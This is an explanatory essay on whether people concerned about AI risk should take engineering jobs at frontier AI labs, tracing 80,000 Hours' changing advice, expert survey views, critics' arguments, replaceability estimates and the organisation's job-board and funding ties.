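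One of the anonymous experts similarly argued that if companies spend more on training now, they have less room to increase spending suddenly later. The expert saw limits to this benefit, because much alignment research does not need the most capable models, and companies that spend more on training also tend to find ways to make it more efficient. The second limit applies directly to an infrastructure engineer. Software that trains a model with less computing time will also work on next year's chips, so it speeds up later progress as well as using up today's slack.

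*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects the idea that researchers should avoid surprises by getting as much as possible out of existing models. Its example is chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons in steps before it answers. A few people discovered the technique well before it was widely known, and labs began training models to use it only once it was. The post argues that this gap slowed progress drastically, but a commenter asked for evidence of "drastically". Without an estimate of how much sooner the labs would otherwise have acted, the example shows only that keeping a discovery quiet can gain some time.

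Faster progress could also mean fewer companies are building powerful AI at the most dangerous moment, which might make it easier for them to agree on rules. But the expert who raised this also listed less time for alignment and governance work among the downsides, and thought the considerations on each side were similar in size.

Another argument is that a careful company should stay ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases this argument on the view that developers' choices determine much of the risk. On this view, a company that tests its safeguards, looks inside its models and holds them back when something seems wrong makes a disaster less likely than one that does not. 80,000 Hours accepts that helping an unusually responsible company could reduce the risk even if AI arrives sooner, provided such a company exists.

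The 6% figure makes this argument stronger than it first appears. If only 6% of an engineer's speed-up reaches the frontier, the other 94% improves the company's position relative to its rivals, so the company gains about 16 hours on them for every hour the frontier moves. For the job to break even, an hour's lead for a careful company would need to be worth only about a sixteenth as much as an hour of extra time for everyone. At a careless company, the same calculation counts against the job, because an hour's lead makes things worse.

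Another of the experts called it extremely irresponsible to speed up AI so that the most safety-minded developers get there first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project objects on different grounds. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

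Amodei has moved some way towards that view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he defends building AI carefully as a way to make companies compete on safety, but concludes that they must now improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He still opposes a pause. If he is right, a careful company has more use for engineers who make its models safer than for those who make its training faster, although it still needs enough of the latter to keep its lead.

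This estimate also leaves out the benefits of AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if powerful AI leads to cures, people will die waiting for it. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely could reasonably give those deaths more weight than the lost safety work. For someone who thinks the risk is substantial and that extra time would reduce it, a short delay in the benefits matters little compared with the chance of losing them altogether.

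### What the numbers cannot settle

The value of a work-year depends on the research done in it. If most safety research turns out to be useless, the 0.027 work-years an engineer loses the field and the 0.1 a researcher adds make almost no difference. The comparison also leaves out objections like George's, which would stand even if the lab job came out ahead.

80,000 Hours thinks that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. The table allows a partial test of this. Ignoring replaceability means setting the share of a job added to 1 for all three jobs, as if nobody were displaced. The lab job is then worth 12 days a year, junior research 173 and the implementation role 298. The order stays the same and the lab job hardly changes, but the junior research job looks almost three times as valuable. An engineer who only wants to know which of these offers to accept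 could therefore ignore replaceability, but doing so would badly mislead an engineer deciding whether to give up a large salary for the junior job or keep looking for a role that is harder to fill.

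## How career advisers have weighed these points

Most published advice on this choice comes from 80,000 Hours, which was fairly open to lab jobs in 2023 and became much warier a year later. Most of its public critics think it still sends too many people to labs, but some of the experts it consulted thought people worry too much about speeding up AI.

### Early advice to engineers

In *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), 80,000 Hours told software engineers that coding experiments could help with some safety questions, so some research teams wanted to hire more engineers. Its early *AI Safety researcher career review* divided technical safety jobs into research and engineering, and called engineering "a good alternative for those who don't want to be a research scientist".

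80,000 Hours wanted these engineers to care about safety themselves, because it thought they would then set better priorities, influence their colleagues and later take their skills to other safety projects. In the same review, it also saw value in having people who understood the risks on AI teams with other aims, where they could promote concern for safety, especially as managers. This is close to an argument for taking an ordinary lab engineering job, but 80,000 Hours later decided that hoping to change a company's culture was a poor main reason to join it.

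In its newer guide to technical safety research, 80,000 Hours distinguishes between research leads and contributors. It thinks that leads probably have more impact in general, but that a person's impact in either role depends mostly on how well the role suits them. An excellent engineer with poor research taste should therefore remain a contributor.

Personal fit includes part of what 80,000 Hours used to call replaceability. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Todd defined fit as how good someone would be at a job compared with other people. In his advice, he therefore still takes into account the gap between an applicant and the next candidate, even though he apologised in 2015 for overstating replaceability.

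### Eleven anonymous experts

80,000 Hours ran an anonymous survey on capabilities jobs before writing its 2023 review of lab jobs. It asked 22 people it knew to have a range of views, and 11 answered. By a rough count, four would take such jobs under some conditions, three would almost always refuse them, and four would decide case by case.

**Those in favour** mostly pointed to skills and influence. One expert wished labs would slow down, but still thought that people early in their careers should probably take a technical lab job if it suited them better than their other options. This expert expected the benefit of the skills to outweigh the harm from a junior employee's work, even if advancing capabilities is quite harmful. The expert also advised applicants to ask about the lab's safety teams first and to avoid jobs such as fundraising or generating hype, which can speed up AI a lot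 and teach little that is useful for safety.

Another expert would take a capabilities job to learn, but only while keeping friends who worry about AI risk and continuing to read about it. This expert recommended only very senior jobs to people who hoped to lobby for safety inside the company. A third was more hopeful about ordinary employees, and advised them to spend at least 95% of their time doing the job well and the rest asking questions and objecting when something seems wrong, because managers listen more to good performers. The fourth thought that much of the benefit of safety researchers comes from their influence on colleagues and organisations, and so wanted people who worry about AI risk to work throughout machine learning.

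**Those against** thought the direct harm was far greater than these benefits. One added that people who join despite their worries weaken the message that conscientious researchers could send by all refusing. Another advised finding an AI company that does not push the frontier and getting a clear statement that its research will stay private. The third advised looking at the team as well as the company, because some companies with a bad reputation have useful safety teams, and some that talk a lot about safety have large teams speeding up AI.

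**Those who would decide case by case** used different tests. One would pursue safety research closely tied to capabilities, though without much confidence. Another was sceptical of capabilities research by default and would accept it only for a large benefit of some other kind. A third advised against work that removes an obstacle to powerful AI, even if the person would learn a lot from it, unless the work clearly helps alignment or comes with careful precautions. This advice would rule out taking the infrastructure job as training for safety work. The same expert told students not to worry, because the vast majority of their projects have little effect.

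The last expert thought the risk depended mainly on whether the leading labs could deal with each other and the public in good faith. In this expert's view, a capabilities job would be worth taking if the employee could honestly make one major lab 1% less inclined to expect another to betray it, but a 0.1% improvement might be too small. The expert advised people who could not judge whether they were having this effect to stay out of capabilities research. An infrastructure engineer would rarely have a chance to affect relations between labs, so this test also counts against most such jobs.

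None of the eleven experts argued that the lab would simply hire someone else. Those who thought one person did little harm pointed instead to the size of the field and the money already going into it, as in the calculation based on 6,000 conference authors. Half of the people asked did not answer, so the four-three-four split is not a poll of the field. Anonymity may have made the answers franker, but it also prevents readers from knowing which experts work at a lab.

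### From the 2023 review to the 2024 revision

In a review of lab jobs that 80,000 Hours published in June 2023, Benjamin Hilton argued that advancing capabilities was probably harmful overall, but that many of the jobs involved, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. He thought people early in their careers would probably have little effect either way, so what they learned usually mattered more. 80,000 Hours guessed that it was sometimes right to recommend potentially harmful capabilities jobs, but said it could easily change its mind.

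In May 2024, 80,000 Hours decided to rewrite the review because, it said, the events of the previous year had made it more concerned. OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in autumn 2023 for alleged dishonesty. After employees threatened to quit, he returned and the board left. Several senior safety staff resigned the following spring. Arden Koehler posted the new version on the Effective Altruism Forum for 80,000 Hours on August 30, 2024.

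| Question | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Should someone worried about AI risk take a job that advances capabilities? | Sometimes, especially a junior one | Not unless they trust the company's leadership and structures |
| How much does career capital matter? | Usually more than direct impact early in a career | It can still matter more, but try to gain it somewhere less harmful |
| How careful are the leading labs? | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seem "reasonably inclined towards safety" | They differ, and OpenAI's recent record is a concern |

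In the revised text, 80,000 Hours warns that the vast majority of jobs at frontier companies mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI. These include sales, recruitment and operations, as well as engineering jobs that make models more powerful. It recommends avoiding all of them unless the applicant trusts the company enough to "feel awesome" about helping it. Under this advice, an engineer offered a job building training infrastructure would decline unless they had that level of trust in the lab.

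The organisation is much keener on four kinds of work: technical safety research and engineering, some governance research, designing policies for releasing models safely, and information security. It thinks some of these jobs are probably among the highest-impact anywhere. They are often hard to fill, and people inside a lab may have access to stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators. Someone in such a job can reduce risk even if the company does harm overall. For example, preventing the theft of a powerful model is probably useful even if the company is careless, unlike generating good publicity for it.

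80,000 Hours also considers "someone else would do it" a weak excuse, for the reasons given earlier. But it revised its advice mainly because it trusted the companies less, not because of new research on hiring. Lower trust could justify different advice even if applicants were as replaceable as before.

Career capital complicates the advice because 80,000 Hours still considers lab experience among the best preparation for AI safety that many people can get. It takes seriously the argument that a slightly harmful job might be worth taking for the good it makes possible later, but worries that people could use this argument to justify unethical work. It recommends trying hard to learn the same skills elsewhere, such as at a large technology firm or a company that builds medical AI products. This is reasonable for someone who needs general engineering experience, but works less well for someone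 who wants an implementation role, which labs often fill internally.

### Which lab jobs to advertise

80,000 Hours also influences these choices through its job board, which had already drawn criticism before the revision. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), Remmelt Ellen objected that the board presented jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems, although some had little to do with safety, such as IT support at OpenAI and product management at Anthropic. He also thought labs could use their safety work to avoid stricter rules and attract other idealistic engineers.

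80,000 Hours removed one software engineering job that Ellen had flagged, because it looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement. It kept most of the others. Hilton replied in February 2024 that working at a lab, even in a role outside safety, could be the best next step for some readers, and that this was the core reason for listing the jobs.

By that summer the policy had changed. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) called OpenAI manipulative and reckless. Raemon wanted Anthropic's jobs removed too, but thought the case for that was less clear. The board's manager replied that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety and now listed only its security and direct safety jobs. He argued that even a reckless company needed good security staff, because its models should not leak to competitors.

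A critic asked the job board's manager how he would recognise a job that was about safety in name only. The manager said he would reconsider a team that published no relevant safety research for about a year, or whose stated goals became less about safety. This test is useful but slow, so an engineer who joined such a team could spend a year on product work before the board stopped advertising its jobs.

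Another critic argued that OpenAI is so well known that anyone who needs a job board to find it is unlikely to contribute much to safety. On this view, the listing helps few good candidates but could persuade someone who was hesitating, because it implies endorsement. This argument assumes that readers take a listing as a recommendation. 80,000 Hours says it does not endorse the employers it lists, and it rewrote its disclaimers after the exchange.

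In late 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 39 jobs at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI, and labelled them all as safety, policy or security roles. This range of jobs is narrower than under the policy Hilton defended, but much broader than Raemon wanted.

### Advice for shorter timelines

Faster progress in AI has changed how 80,000 Hours weighs training against immediate work. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager called the situation "all-hands-on-deck" and considered it quite plausible that AI would transform the world within five years. The board stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, but kept junior ones because they teach skills that people can later use in AI safety. It makes no such exception for ordinary engineering jobs at the three labs, so the organisation accepts the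 career-capital argument much more readily when the job itself is harmless.

Todd published a new edition of his book *80,000 Hours* in May 2026, which 80,000 Hours describes as completely revised, with a big new section on AI. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution for its release, he advised people to plan for the years when they could have the most impact, probably just before and after AI matches people at most work. He suggested planning for at least the next five to ten years.

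Todd argued that training could be worthwhile even on a five-year horizon, because someone who spent a year becoming 20% more productive would recover the lost time in roughly four or five years. This is slightly optimistic. If training takes up one of the five years, the other four produce 4.8 years' worth of work, compared with five for someone who started immediately. The gain would have to be 25% to break even. Todd added that people can often gain more than 20%.

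Lab experience takes longer to produce a net benefit. An engineer who spent two of the five years on training infrastructure would have to be 67% more productive in the remaining three to match five years of safety research, even ignoring any harm done at the lab. General experience is unlikely to raise productivity that much, but getting an implementation role instead of a junior research job might.

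Todd called the question of whether to work at a frontier company complicated. He considered labs some of the best places for technical safety research, partly because a good idea does little until someone builds it into a product. He did not rule out helping a more careful company win. But he warned that it is very convenient to conclude that the most useful job is at a famous company that pays well, so people who conclude this should question their motives and have a concrete plan. They could also write down what they would do if the company broke a promise, and ask friends to hold them to it.

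Todd thought most people should join only a company whose mission they agree with. Those who disagree tend to leave within a couple of years, and he said almost everyone at OpenAI who was especially concerned about safety had left. That was an exaggeration, since hundreds of OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* two months later. But people can sign a statement about the risks and still believe in the company, and Todd was mainly thinking of those who don't believe in it. He wanted a few of them at every leading lab, but doubted that many could last.

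80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells people who already work at a lab that they have rare expertise and influence "that may disappear soon". It credits current OpenAI employees with winning clarifications and commitments from the company about its political activities. Its other two examples are people who left OpenAI. Jade Leung is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project. Their careers suggest that lab experience can be valuable elsewhere, but both had worked on governance or policy, so this is weak evidence of what a former infrastructure engineer could do.

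### Critics who would keep people out of labs

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the organisation's guidelines were very wrong. He thought it reasonable to join a lab to do safety work if the applicant had checked that the work was legitimate and would not end up advancing capabilities. But he called it indefensible for someone who shares his worries to build frontier models to gain career capital or influence. He estimated that only hundreds of people, or perhaps a few thousand, were directly advancing the frontier in dangerous ways, and said that anyone who needed experience with AI could get it elsewhere. The 2024 revision is much closer to his view than the 2023 review was, though 80,000 Hours still won't say that taking such a job for the training is always wrong.

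Another critic, writing in 2025, tells every software engineer who asks to stay out of frontier labs, even their safety teams. This critic thinks most safety work at labs enables or excuses further scaling and leaves the hard problems unsolved. The post also answers several common reasons for joining:

- **Learning on the job.** Anyone good enough for a lab to hire as a machine-learning researcher can probably already do good research elsewhere, and labs offer little mentorship.
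- **Warning the public.** Labs reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, and some of those people already say privately that they would speak out. A newcomer is unlikely to know more than they do.
- **Being better than the next candidate.** The critic accepts that the engineer might advance capabilities no more than someone else would, but doubts that they could improve safety much, and thinks policy work offers a better chance.

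The first point is weaker for infrastructure engineers, who may be excellent at running large computing systems but not ready to do research. The second point applies the replaceability argument to the good that insiders might do. If three senior people would already raise the alarm, a fourth person with less access adds little unless the others stay silent.

The critic recommends policy and technical governance work, or research at independent organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. Todd agrees that people have done excellent work outside the labs, but the work he gives as an example, putting research into products, is harder to do there. Engineers at an independent group can design a monitoring system, but someone inside the lab has to make it work on the lab's agents.

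Defenders of lab safety teams make much the same point. One argued in a forum discussion that safety work matters only if labs use it, and that a group that developed its safety plan in secret would miss the feedback from trying it on real products. Andy Jones of Anthropic and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind have encouraged engineers to apply for safety work at their companies. Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite serious doubts about whether any company should build such systems.

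In the comments on Ellen's post, one reader defended even safety staff who have little power, arguing that they can keep track of what the lab is doing, talk to capabilities researchers over lunch, and leave a record of internal concerns. Ellen replied that this would convince him only if some of them blew the whistle on bad engineering practices, and asked when they would do so if not now. Since then, some employees have spoken out as they left and others have signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But Ellen had asked for evidence of specific wrongdoing, which public concern about the overall pace of AI does not quite provide.

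### Advisers' ties to labs and funders

80,000 Hours' review of lab jobs links to an article by Holden Karnofsky and discloses that he co-founded Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), 80,000 Hours' largest funder. The 2023 version mentioned only this connection. The revised version adds that he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Carlsmith also worked for Coefficient Giving before he joined Anthropic.

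Shah was working at a lab when he gave feedback on the revised review and on the guide to technical safety research. Todd gave his interview on a podcast that carried an advertisement for Anthropic's Claude.

These ties give readers a reason to look for favourable treatment of labs, especially Anthropic. 80,000 Hours tells people to avoid most jobs at every frontier company, including Anthropic, unless they trust the company. But it lists more jobs at Anthropic than at either of the other two labs, and its 2024 account of recent scandals is mostly about OpenAI. Anthropic may have advertised more safety jobs and had fewer scandals by then. Readers who suspect bias can check the individual jobs more easily than the organisation's general impression of a company.

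### What the disagreements are about

Todd thinks the disagreement over lab jobs comes mostly from different estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People who consider catastrophe very likely and alignment research hopeless tend to see an indefinite pause as the only option, which working at a lab does not help bring about. Those who think humanity will probably avoid catastrophe, and that AI development will continue anyway, are more eager to work at labs and improve the odds.

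This explains the 2025 critic's position better than it explains Mowshowitz's. Mowshowitz is also very worried about AI, but he thinks it acceptable to take a lab job in real safety work. The two differ more about whether such work can help than about how dangerous AI is. Trust matters as well, since people who agree on the risk can disagree about whether OpenAI's alignment team does the work described in its job advertisements.

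| Disagreement | Main source |
|---|---|
| Does one more capabilities engineer matter? | Replaceability and the size of the field |
| Would a new employee add to the warnings that other insiders would give? | Replaceability |
| Is a lab job worth taking mainly for the training? | How harmful acceleration is, and how much time is left to use the skills |
| Should anyone join a lab's safety team? | Whether safety research can work in time |
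| Is it good to help a careful company stay ahead? | Trust in the company, and how much the risk depends on who builds powerful AI |
| Should a job board list OpenAI's safety jobs? | Trust in the company |

The first disagreement is partly about whom to count. If 1,000 people push the frontier forward, which fits Mowshowitz's estimate, one more person is proportionally six times as large an addition as one more among the 6,000 conference authors. But agreeing on the number would not settle what to advise. The 2025 critic still opposes joining after accepting that someone else might do the same capabilities work, and 80,000 Hours sees a moral case for refusing harmful work even if it would get done anyway.

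Even if the lab could replace an engineer within a week, these advisers would therefore say much the same about the infrastructure job. Mowshowitz and the 2025 critic would tell the engineer to turn it down, and so would 80,000 Hours unless the engineer trusted the company. If the lab offered a place on its safety team instead, 80,000 Hours would encourage the engineer to consider it seriously, Mowshowitz would ask whether the job was real safety work, and the 2025 critic would still say no.
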